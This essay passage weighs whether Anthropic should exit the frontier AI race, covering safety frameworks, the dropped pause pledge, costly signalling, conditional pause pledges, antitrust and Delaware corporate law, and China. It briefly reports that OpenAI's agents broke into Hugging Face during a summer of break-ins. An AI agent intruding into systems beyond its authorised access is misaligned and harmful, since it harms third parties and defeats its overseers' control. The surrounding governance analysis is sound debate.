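The order of events suggests imitation, but Anthropic wasn't the only source of the idea. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined the company, developed and promoted it with METR in 2023. The British government also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit that November. OpenAI and Google would probably have published something within a year or so anyway. Anthropic may have led them to publish some months earlier and made it more likely that the documents would link particular dangers to particular safeguards.

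Developers also don't always follow through on a promise to write a framework. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, both made the Seoul pledge. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute gave Mistral an F and Z.ai a D− for safety frameworks and recommended that both publish a full one.

Law now prompts some of the safety measures that other developers once copied from the cautious one. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice set expectations for how developers manage severe risks. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

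Karnofsky thinks lawmakers are far more willing to require what developers already do than something nobody has tried. If he is right, Anthropic's example had much of its effect through legislation. Those laws would remain if Anthropic left the race, so it would lose only its influence on future rules and practices.

That influence could still be considerable, because existing laws leave many decisions to the companies. Under the European code, a developer may proceed only if it considers the severe risks acceptable, and it judges this largely by its own framework. A stronger or weaker framework at one leading company could raise or lower expectations of the others.

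Published risk reports are a newer practice. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic describes the risks from all its models, including those it uses only internally. Karnofsky says an earlier report on safeguards helped inside the company, because staff who wanted to weaken a protection knew they would have to explain it in the next update. Other developers can copy this practice with little effort, but if they do, it will be hard to tell whether they are following Anthropic or responding to new laws and the summer's break-ins.

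The same problem arises with outside evaluators. METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic went further than most such reviews. But Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both expanding their work with outside evaluators by the end of September, soon after both had serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute had already praised OpenAI for its range of outside testing. So OpenAI probably doesn't need Anthropic's example here, and may have something to teach Anthropic. Huo also questions the evaluators' independence and the quality of their science.

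Companies have copied retreats as well as precautions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped commitments to pause. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI had added its clause about rivals' releases the year before Anthropic's change, so Anthropic didn't start the retreat. But Anthropic's change made it harder to point to a leading company that was keeping its commitment.

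Anthropic may have more influence through a standards body it is planning with OpenAI and Google. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. If Anthropic left the race, the other two could continue without it, but they might agree on weaker rules. A developer thinking of leaving would have some reason to wait until the rules were in place.

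On this evidence, Anthropic's continued presence might make its rivals' work a few percent safer. That would be too little to outweigh the benefit of its leaving if rivals took over half of its work, but enough if they took over 70 percent.

### The pledge to pause

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on its scaling policy, and he defends the company's decision to drop its implied promise to pause even if other developers don't. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he isn't neutral, but he knows how the old policy worked inside the company.

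Karnofsky believes Anthropic's written target led to one important improvement, which was stronger protection against people getting Claude's help with chemical and biological weapons. Engineers had to build filters, product teams had to keep them running, and sales staff had to deal with customers whose legitimate requests the filters blocked. He thinks Anthropic wouldn't have reached the same level of protection without a written target that applied to all of them. He is less sure that the result justified the effort.

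The next targets were much harder. Anthropic expected that within about two years its models would reach capabilities for which the old policy would have required protection against theft by state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down about as much. He thinks the requirement also distorted the company's judgment. Concluding that a model had crossed a threshold would have had drastic consequences for the business, so staff had a reason to conclude that it hadn't. He now prefers ambitious but achievable targets, along with reports that describe the risk whatever it is.

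Karnofsky adds that a voluntary pause was never the main purpose of these policies. METR's original proposal allowed an escape clause for a company whose rivals were racing ahead. He doesn't rule out a unilateral pause and has written privately about when one might be right, but he doubts that anyone could define those circumstances well enough to promise a pause in advance.

Critics replied that Anthropic had not presented its policy as conditional. One said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and another said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what. A third critic objected to the idea that some developers are cautious by nature, arguing that a company that drops its precautions to keep up with a careless one should no longer be called cautious.

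That last objection matters most for the decision to stay or leave, because it concerns how careful Anthropic will be when the pressure is greatest. Doubt about that caution reduces the expected loss from its exit. If someone had given Anthropic a 60 percent chance of still having a relative hazard of 0.7 at that point, and a 40 percent chance of having fallen to its rivals' level of 1, its expected relative hazard would have been 0.82. If the policy change reversed those odds, the figure would rise to 0.88, and an exit would lower risk at recapture rates up to 88 percent instead of 82.

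The change also counts in Anthropic's favor in one respect, because the company announced it, gave its reasons, and did so before it thought any of its models posed a high risk of catastrophe. A company that meant to deceive people could have kept the promise until it became inconvenient. But a promise gives outsiders little protection if the company withdraws it as soon as it expects it to be burdensome. The episode shows that Anthropic won't commit itself in advance, but not what its leaders would do with a model they knew to be dangerous.

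The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to restore the pledge. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the institute's reviewers, says companies across the industry now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

### Is the world better with Anthropic in it?

Joe Carlsmith made a case for Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), written when he left a philanthropic funder to help design Claude's character. He thinks frontier developers can do some useful things better than others can, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. These include setting an example in testing for danger, publishing research on the newest models, giving governments credible evidence of risk, and switching large numbers of AI systems to safety research at the right moment. He judges that these benefits outweigh Anthropic's contribution to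 the race, and he feels worse about the current situation when he imagines it without the company.

He has serious doubts about this. He notes that the comparison can mislead because Anthropic's staff would be doing something else if the company didn't exist, and that it may already employ too many of the people who care about safety. He is also wary of arguments that depend on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business. This caution matters because several of the most valuable actions on his list, such as calling for a pause, could badly hurt the company.

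Carlsmith puts the chance that frontier AI will destroy humanity's future at a double-digit percentage, and he sees a serious chance that Anthropic will cause or contribute to that. He thinks nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that the only respectable reason to try is that someone else might do it anyway. He doesn't think Anthropic should shut down alone, partly because some of its competitors say they will keep going whatever others do. But he thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the race and turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it shares freely, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

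The AI safety advocate Mikhail Samin disputes the claim that Anthropic is unusually likely to do the right thing. He argues that its leaders gave early investors and employees the impression that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Dustin Moskovitz, one of those investors, believed this was a policy. Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and presented it as an advance on the best existing models. Some employees have said there was never an explicit commitment. Carlsmith thinks a broken promise would count against the company, but he takes its decision to hold Claude back in 2022 as a sign that its reluctance to push the frontier was real, even if it didn't last.

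Samin also accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken the regulation that its own strategy depends on. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from AI, would originally have let the state act against a developer before any harm occurred. Anthropic asked for changes to that provision, among others. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a narrower law that mostly requires developers to publish information.

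This record partly supports both the company's admirers and Samin. Anthropic supported transparency rules earlier than most rivals, but it has been much less keen on rules that could stop a developer from releasing a model. If its lobbying makes governments less willing to impose such rules, its presence makes rivals more dangerous in this respect. Carlsmith himself suspects he would have pushed harder for regulation than the company has.

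Samin's criticisms are partly about Anthropic's past, as is the claim that its founders sped up AI. Before leaving OpenAI, several founders worked on GPT-2, GPT-3 and research showing that models improve predictably as they get larger. That research gave every developer a reason to build bigger models. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic's researchers helped accelerate the field.

An exit can't undo any of that. Someone could sensibly think that founding Anthropic was a mistake but that it shouldn't leave now, since leaving might do harm if its rivals would take over its staff and computers. Anthropic's history matters to the decision mainly as evidence of how it will behave later.

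### Safety research that needs a frontier model

Anthropic's founders argued that they had to work on frontier models because some dangers would appear only in systems with nearly human ability, and some safety methods would work only on large models. Since then, researchers without frontier models of their own have learned to do much of this work.

Researchers outside frontier developers can test how models behave. Anthropic audited rivals' models in 2025 through services available to any customer, and it released its auditing tool for free. Researchers can also study the inner workings of open-weight models, which are only a few months behind the best closed models in ability. An organization with no frontier model could do most of this work as well as Anthropic does.

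Other safety work is much harder to do outside a frontier developer. Only a developer can easily change how it trains its newest model, watch thousands of agents doing real research inside the company, or examine a model months before release. Anthropic's protections against weapons misuse also had to work in a product with millions of users without blocking too many legitimate requests. And if AI systems come to do most safety research, the developer with the best model could do far more of it than anyone else.

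Some of the second kind of research would continue at OpenAI and Google if Anthropic left, especially if they hired its safety staff. As an invented example, suppose Anthropic does 40 percent of the world's safety research, half of that work needs its own frontier models, and rivals would replace half of the work that does. The field would then lose a tenth of its safety research. That is less than half the loss in Gan's example, where a quarter less safety knowledge led all the labs to race at full speed.

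Losing a tenth of the research could matter if it included the most important part. The rivals might also keep their results inside their companies, whereas Anthropic has published a lot of its work. But research that depends on building a stronger model adds to the danger it is meant to reduce. Carlsmith thinks the field has sometimes worried too much about this, though he sees arguments on both sides.

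### Spending everything on safety

Spending the whole budget on safety research, as Dickens proposes, would preserve more of this work than closing down would. If Anthropic could spend all its cash, including the proceeds of its share sale, on safety research at $10 billion a year, the money would last about 21 years.

Without revenue, though, its computing contracts would use up the money in about two years. If it could cancel the SpaceX deals, it might last three years while still spending $10 billion a year on research. During that time it would have far more chips than any safety organization has ever had. It could also earn something by selling its existing models, but less each month as they fell behind.

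If Anthropic left the frontier race, its investors would object. They bought shares in a company that promised to build better models, and they could argue in court that its leaders had wasted their money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit, and its founders control enough votes to resist a shareholder revolt. Nobody has tested whether those protections would cover a decision to give up most of the value of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

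Once the cash ran out, the organization would need donors, but few foundations could afford even a fraction of its current spending. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, but it consists largely of Anthropic shares, which would lose much of their value in an exit. The law would not let the founders sell first and announce the exit afterwards. They could sell gradually over several years, use the proceeds to fund research by independent safety groups, and leave the race later, but the company would be advancing the frontier in the meantime.

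This is also an argument for staying even if Anthropic is no safer than its rivals. If its founders and employees gave away $50 billion over the next decade (an invented figure), they could fund far more outside safety research than exists now. The money would help only if it arrived in time, and forecasters who expect AI to automate research in 2027 have little reason to count on donations in 2035.

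The organization would also need other companies' models, because its own would soon be out of date. Dickens thinks much safety research could continue on existing models. Some could, but models change quickly. Claude Opus 4.7 interfered so much less often than Opus 4.6 that a thorough study of the older model would have been a poor guide to the newer one.

Rivals would let a developer that had left the race use their models as an ordinary customer, since they already sell access to almost anyone. They might give it more access than they do now, because they restrict competitors partly for fear of copying, and it would be less of a threat once it had stopped training frontier models. It would also have enough money not to depend on fees from the companies it examined, which would remove one of the doubts about outside evaluators.

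Each developer would still control the best access, which is to its unreleased models, training methods and records of accidents. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and OpenAI or Google might redact more for a former rival that publicly accused them of endangering the world. In the 2025 exercise, each company could test the other's models because each had something the other wanted. A developer that planned to become a safety organization would do better to sign long-term access agreements while it still had a frontier model to offer in return.

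## How rivals and governments would respond

Supporters of an exit expect most of its benefit to come from changing what others do. If a developer with 30 percent of frontier effort and a relative hazard of 0.75 left, and rivals recaptured 90 percent of its effort, risk would rise by about 5 percent if nothing else changed. A 10 percent chance that the exit led governments to adopt rules that halved the remaining risk would be enough to cancel that increase. That 10 percent would have to be in addition to any chance the developer had of winning the same rules by staying and lobbying for them.

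### Why people might believe an exit

A costly signal is an action that makes sense only for someone who has the belief or quality it is meant to show. For example, a used-car buyer can learn much more from a three-year warranty than from the seller's claim that the car is reliable, because any seller can make that claim, but offering the warranty would be ruinous if the car were bad.

A company's warnings about AI can sound like sales talk, because it might issue them either out of fear of its technology or to make that technology sound powerful. Amodei says critics have accused Anthropic of hype for discussing the risks. Leaving the race would be more convincing, since a company that didn't believe its own warnings would have little reason to give up hundreds of billions of dollars.

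Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a company's leaders sincerely believe their technology could kill everyone. If sincere leaders issue warnings 90 percent of the time and insincere ones 60 percent of the time, a warning raises the official's estimate only to 27 percent. If sincere leaders would close the company 10 percent of the time and insincere ones 0.5 percent of the time, a closure raises the estimate from 20 to 83 percent.

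Staying in the race can also undermine a company's warnings. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes people who sincerely expect AI to become powerful enough to destroy the world within three years and keep building it at full speed. He writes that a natural reaction is to wonder whether they belong to a death cult. A politician might more charitably conclude that they don't believe their own warnings.

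An official who already thinks AI executives are honest but mistaken would learn little from an exit alone. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, it said only that he had not been "consistently candid", which gave outsiders no evidence to judge the decision by. To persuade such an official, a departing developer would probably have to publish the test results that prompted its exit and let outside evaluators check them, even though those results might help rivals build a more capable model.

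### How the signal could fail

Observers might mistake an exit for a business failure. Companies with no safety worries might close 5 percent of the time instead of 0.5 percent, perhaps because of debt or weak sales. In that case, a closure would raise the official's estimate to 33 percent instead of 83. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) raises the same suspicion about even a joint pause, which it says could be "a convenient public reason for a plateau" in the models' performance. It adds that a slowdown might help the leading companies put off strict laws and block smaller competitors. If Anthropic left, skeptics could point to how much it owes for computing. An exit would most clearly signal concern about safety if the company had growing sales and easy access to money, but such a company would also give up the most by leaving.

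People may also doubt that a halt will last. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* includes the objection that one company's halt is "not credible without assurances". An exit is more convincing than a pause because a company that has lost its staff can't easily start again, but this also means it can't easily reverse the decision if leaving was a mistake.

The company would also lose its seat in negotiations. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, criticizes Anthropic's plan at length but lists commercial success as extremely useful for influencing policy. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei describes another kind of influence, which a company would lose if it stopped hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then take much more interest in that practice.

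Being a frontier developer has given Anthropic limited influence on government so far. It didn't stop the Pentagon from excluding the company. Former executives could still testify to Congress after an exit, and legislators might trust them more once they no longer had a product to sell.

A company can also send this signal only once. If it leaves before governments are ready to act, it can't leave again after a worse incident. Suppose an exit today had a 5 percent chance of producing effective rules, and an exit after stronger evidence had a 15 percent chance. Waiting would be better if there were more than a one-in-three chance that the company would still be willing to leave then and that it would not be too late. Anyone who distrusts Anthropic's promises, or expects AI to automate research in 2027, might put that chance below one in three.

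The writer Scott Alexander objects in *Against SURA* (2026) that leaving would also weaken the world's backup plan. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that companies, employees and countries should stop building dangerous AI whatever others do. Alexander would prefer a global pause. If that fails, he thinks the leading companies that take alignment seriously should pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts, and use the time to make their most advanced models safe. A company that had already left couldn't take part.

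Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that a global pause probably won't happen, so the backup plan matters, but thinks reasonable calls to stop would probably help both the pause and the backup plan. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead when the time comes to use it. If so, an exit would sacrifice less of the backup plan than Alexander fears, unless the companies that paused together had a much longer joint lead.

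Vitalik objects more fundamentally that the backup plan rests on the same reasoning as open nationalism, that because AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, we should get there first. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says an agreement to stop is still his first choice and accepts that the careful companies might fail to pause together. The two seem to differ mainly over how far to trust a company's judgment of its own goodness, which is also the weak point in any company's estimate of its relative hazard.

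### The response to Amodei's September essay

In early September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying the industry was gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, then estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI would cause a mass-extinction event this decade, according to 凤凰网's *AI三大死敌罕见联手！马斯克、Aaltman支持Anthropic CEO“全球放缓AI”呼吁* (2026). On September 12, Amodei published his first essay on pacing.

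Dario Amodei's rivals agreed with him almost at once. *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) reports that Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and that Musk wrote, "Dario is right". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, with Google the fourth to do so. A supporter of a pause had pointed out in an online discussion that Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had both previously said they would stop if others did.

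Amodei had proposed three steps, but Anthropic promised to take only one on its own, which was to give outside evaluators lasting access to the company, much like an employee's. The other two were joint limits on the pace of AI among companies in democratic countries and an agreement that included authoritarian governments. Within hours, Altman promised evaluators the same access to OpenAI. He also told Fortune that OpenAI might not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of the safety situation. Delaying the sale could cost OpenAI a lot, but Anthropic went ahead with its own sale in November.

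President Trump rejected a slowdown within days because he feared that the United States would lose ground to China, EconoTimes reports. The companies said they agreed to a slowdown, which was Amodei's main request, but the government whose legal help he wanted refused it.

Some people give Coxon's resignation part of the credit for the companies' response. It was a small sacrifice that signaled sincere concern, and Mowshowitz argues that people who quit major developers and raise the alarm obviously have an effect. But nobody can tell how much the resignation added, because Anthropic had also just reported that people had tried to use Claude for research that could help them make biological weapons, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* lists the break-in, the weapons report and the growing number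 of warnings as causes of the sudden alarm.

The episode is good evidence that rivals will publicly endorse slowing down together. It is much weaker evidence that they would slow down after one company left, because agreeing that everybody should slow down commits a company to very little. Martin thinks each company still won't slow down alone without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. AI stocks fell the following week, so some investors may have thought a joint slowdown was possible.

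### Whether anyone has matched a pause

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed its own security failures. The company stopped to fix a problem and didn't make its pauses conditional on other developers pausing. There is no public sign that Anthropic or Google stopped training in response, and Anthropic's models kept improving quickly.

Anthropic's delay of November 30 was closer to an invitation, since Amodei announced it alongside proposals for laws that would bind every frontier company. But Amodei won't impose the most demanding part, a proposed 60- to 90-day wait, on Anthropic unless its competitors accept it too, as Häggström points out. Mowshowitz, reviewing Amodei's essay two days later, notes that OpenAI also wants to pace development. By December 5, no rival had publicly postponed a training run to match Anthropic's delay.

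A company can't rearrange a training schedule in five days, and a rival could slow down without announcing it. Rivals also had little reason to respond if the delay sets Anthropic back by only a few days, as the AI Futures Project estimates. A better test will come in January, when Anthropic decides whether to start the training run or wait longer.

Even three pauses that nobody matched would be consistent with a matching rate as high as 63 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. An exit would also be much larger than any of these pauses, so the rate might not apply to it.

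Governments may respond to sacrifices smaller than leaving the race. After Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, called for a German AI safety institute. A supporter of a pause attributes her call to both the model's abilities and Anthropic's decision to withhold it. But the model's skill at finding software flaws might have alarmed Plattner just as much if Anthropic had released it.

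### Stopping only if the others stop

A company that doesn't want to be the only one to leave the race can promise to stop if its rivals do. The table shows invented payoffs for one of two competing firms, and the other firm's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival stops | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm stops | 3 | 0 |
| Firm races | 4 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both firms race and get 1 instead of 3. Suppose each firm can now choose between racing and signing a pledge to stop for as long as the other does. If both sign, both stop and get 3. If only one signs, the pledge's condition isn't met, so both race and get 1. Signing never leaves a firm worse off than refusing. The firms still face a coordination problem, in which each needs some confidence that the other will sign and keep its word.

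That depends on detecting cheating. Suppose both firms sign and one secretly keeps racing. It gets 4 if it escapes detection and 1 if the other firm finds out and restarts at once. It then gains by cheating only if its chance of escaping detection is above two thirds. Verification has to be better when the lead is more valuable. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, cheating would be worthwhile with any chance of escape above 22 percent.

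*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic's June essay asks for several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others have stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Evaluators working inside each company could do some of the checking, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. These evaluators could probably spot a large training run at a known data center, but they would have more trouble spotting small experiments or work at an undeclared site.

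Conditional pledges can also leave every company waiting for others to stop. Suppose company B will stop once one competitor has stopped, and company C will stop once two have. If company A leaves, B stops and then C does, but if B also requires two, neither stops. Anthropic's pledge depends on the other developers at or near the frontier, so one competitor's exit wouldn't satisfy it. Advocates of exit who rely on rivals' pledges therefore need to check what each pledge requires.

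Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a step between a conditional pledge and leaving the race. One company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too, and move the staff to alignment and product work. If other companies didn't follow, it would resume. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. Irving also disputes that conditional pledges are easier to get than pauses, because keeping one requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' actions, which companies seldom do.

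A company gives up less in a limited pause than by closing, so a pause is a weaker signal to rivals and governments. But the company keeps its staff and computers and can try again later, which makes a pause a better first move than closing if the company is unsure how others would respond.

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. This would put one careful project in the lead instead of stopping everyone. But OpenAI decides which projects qualify, and it has shown no sign of applying the promise to Anthropic, even though forecasters expect AI to automate research in 2027.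 If Anthropic left the race, the promise would lose its most obvious beneficiary.

### Whether competition law allows a joint pause

American competition law treats one company's decision to stop very differently from an agreement among companies to stop. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so Felstead sees little legal risk in a company deciding by itself to stop.

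Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, which means they don't consider any justification. An agreement to limit output is a standard example, and a joint pause takes the form of an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause and notify the others, who would then pause work on similar models. Felstead thinks a formal agreement to do this could be illegal per se. The arrangement would be easier to defend if each company signed a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. Even then, one company's failed test would limit another company's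 output. Notification, verification and penalties would help make a pause work, but they would also help a prosecutor prove that an agreement existed.

A court might reject a safety justification even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Courts might be more sympathetic to frontier AI companies because the worst harms from AI would fall on people who never bought the product. But the companies would have to risk years of lawsuits, including claims for triple damages, to test that defense.

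Public pledges also carry some antitrust risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, with inviting its rival to end a price war during a call with stock analysts, and Valassis settled. A promise to stop building models if competitors also stop has a similar form, although its purpose is different and no agency seems to have objected to Anthropic's.

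Governments could remove most of this obstacle. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and they could use new guidance to clarify when a safety pause would get the more flexible treatment. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified danger levels, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Until governments act, competition law gives a cautious developer a reason to act alone, since leaving the race is legally much safer than agreeing with its rivals to slow down.

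### The argument about China

Amodei, as quoted by Lifland, rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". That argument is stronger against a national pause than against one company's exit. Suppose Anthropic were nine months ahead of the best Chinese developer and three months ahead of OpenAI. Its exit would cut the American lead to six months. If OpenAI were level with Anthropic, the lead would stay at nine months. Most of Anthropic's chips and staff would also remain in the United States. Losing one of several leaders could slow American progress later, but it wouldn't put China ahead.

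The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China". American officials would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the Chinese government seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This plan is a national version of a limited pause, and it needs a government that can stop every American company and negotiate for them.

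One company's exit would be a much weaker signal to Beijing. It would show Chinese leaders that some American executives were frightened enough to give up a fortune, but not what Washington was prepared to give up. Trump's rejection of a slowdown suggests that Washington wasn't prepared to give up much.

An exit might still matter if China has its own reasons to slow down. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. If they are right, an exit accompanied by good evidence that the danger is real could help Chinese officials recognize it. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue, criticizes opponents for treating proposals for a mutual pause as if they called for America to stop alone. The dialogue's supporter of a pause admits that China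 might refuse an agreement or secretly break one.

American chip policy makes any signal harder for China to trust. Amodei's September plan includes strict limits on chip exports to countries that won't put safety first, and his November essay supports three bills on the subject. Chinese officials could reasonably see a slowdown with those conditions as an attempt to keep America ahead. Vitalik thinks people who expect AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution will naturally object to a small group in one country controlling it. A company that gave up its lead would be harder to accuse of seeking an advantage, but its American rivals would still be ahead.

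### What a listed company owes its shareholders

Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Courts generally uphold the directors' decision if they were well informed, had no personal stake in it, and chose something that someone of sound judgment would approve.

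An ordinary company has less freedom. In 2010, a Delaware court ruled against the founders of Craigslist, the classified ads website, who had adopted a takeover defense partly to protect its community-minded way of operating. The court said that directors of a for-profit corporation couldn't openly reject the goal of increasing its value for shareholders. Delaware created public benefit corporations three years later.

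The form protects directors from some lawsuits, but it doesn't require them to stop developing AI. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors balanced the different interests, so members of the public who think the company is endangering them can't use this rule. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Shareholders who objected to an exit might also argue that it abandons the company's purpose of developing AI responsibly. The directors could answer that responsible development sometimes means stopping.

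The company's board can normally end frontier training by itself, just as it could cancel a product. Dissolving the company or selling nearly all its assets requires approval from both the board and shareholders with a majority of the voting power. The founders' special shares would help them win a shareholder vote.

If Anthropic's leaders were secretly planning to leave the frontier race when they sold shares in November, buyers could sue over what the prospectus left out. A decision based on evidence that emerged after the sale would be easier to defend, particularly since the company had warned investors about human extinction.

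Creditors might be a bigger obstacle than shareholders. A company that dissolves has to pay its debts, or set money aside for them, before its owners get anything. Anthropic has promised its suppliers far more than it has in cash, so a full closure could easily end in bankruptcy. A judge would then oversee the sale of its assets, and Anthropic might be unable to stop a careless rival from buying them. To keep control of its models, Anthropic would have to stop frontier training while it could still pay its bills.
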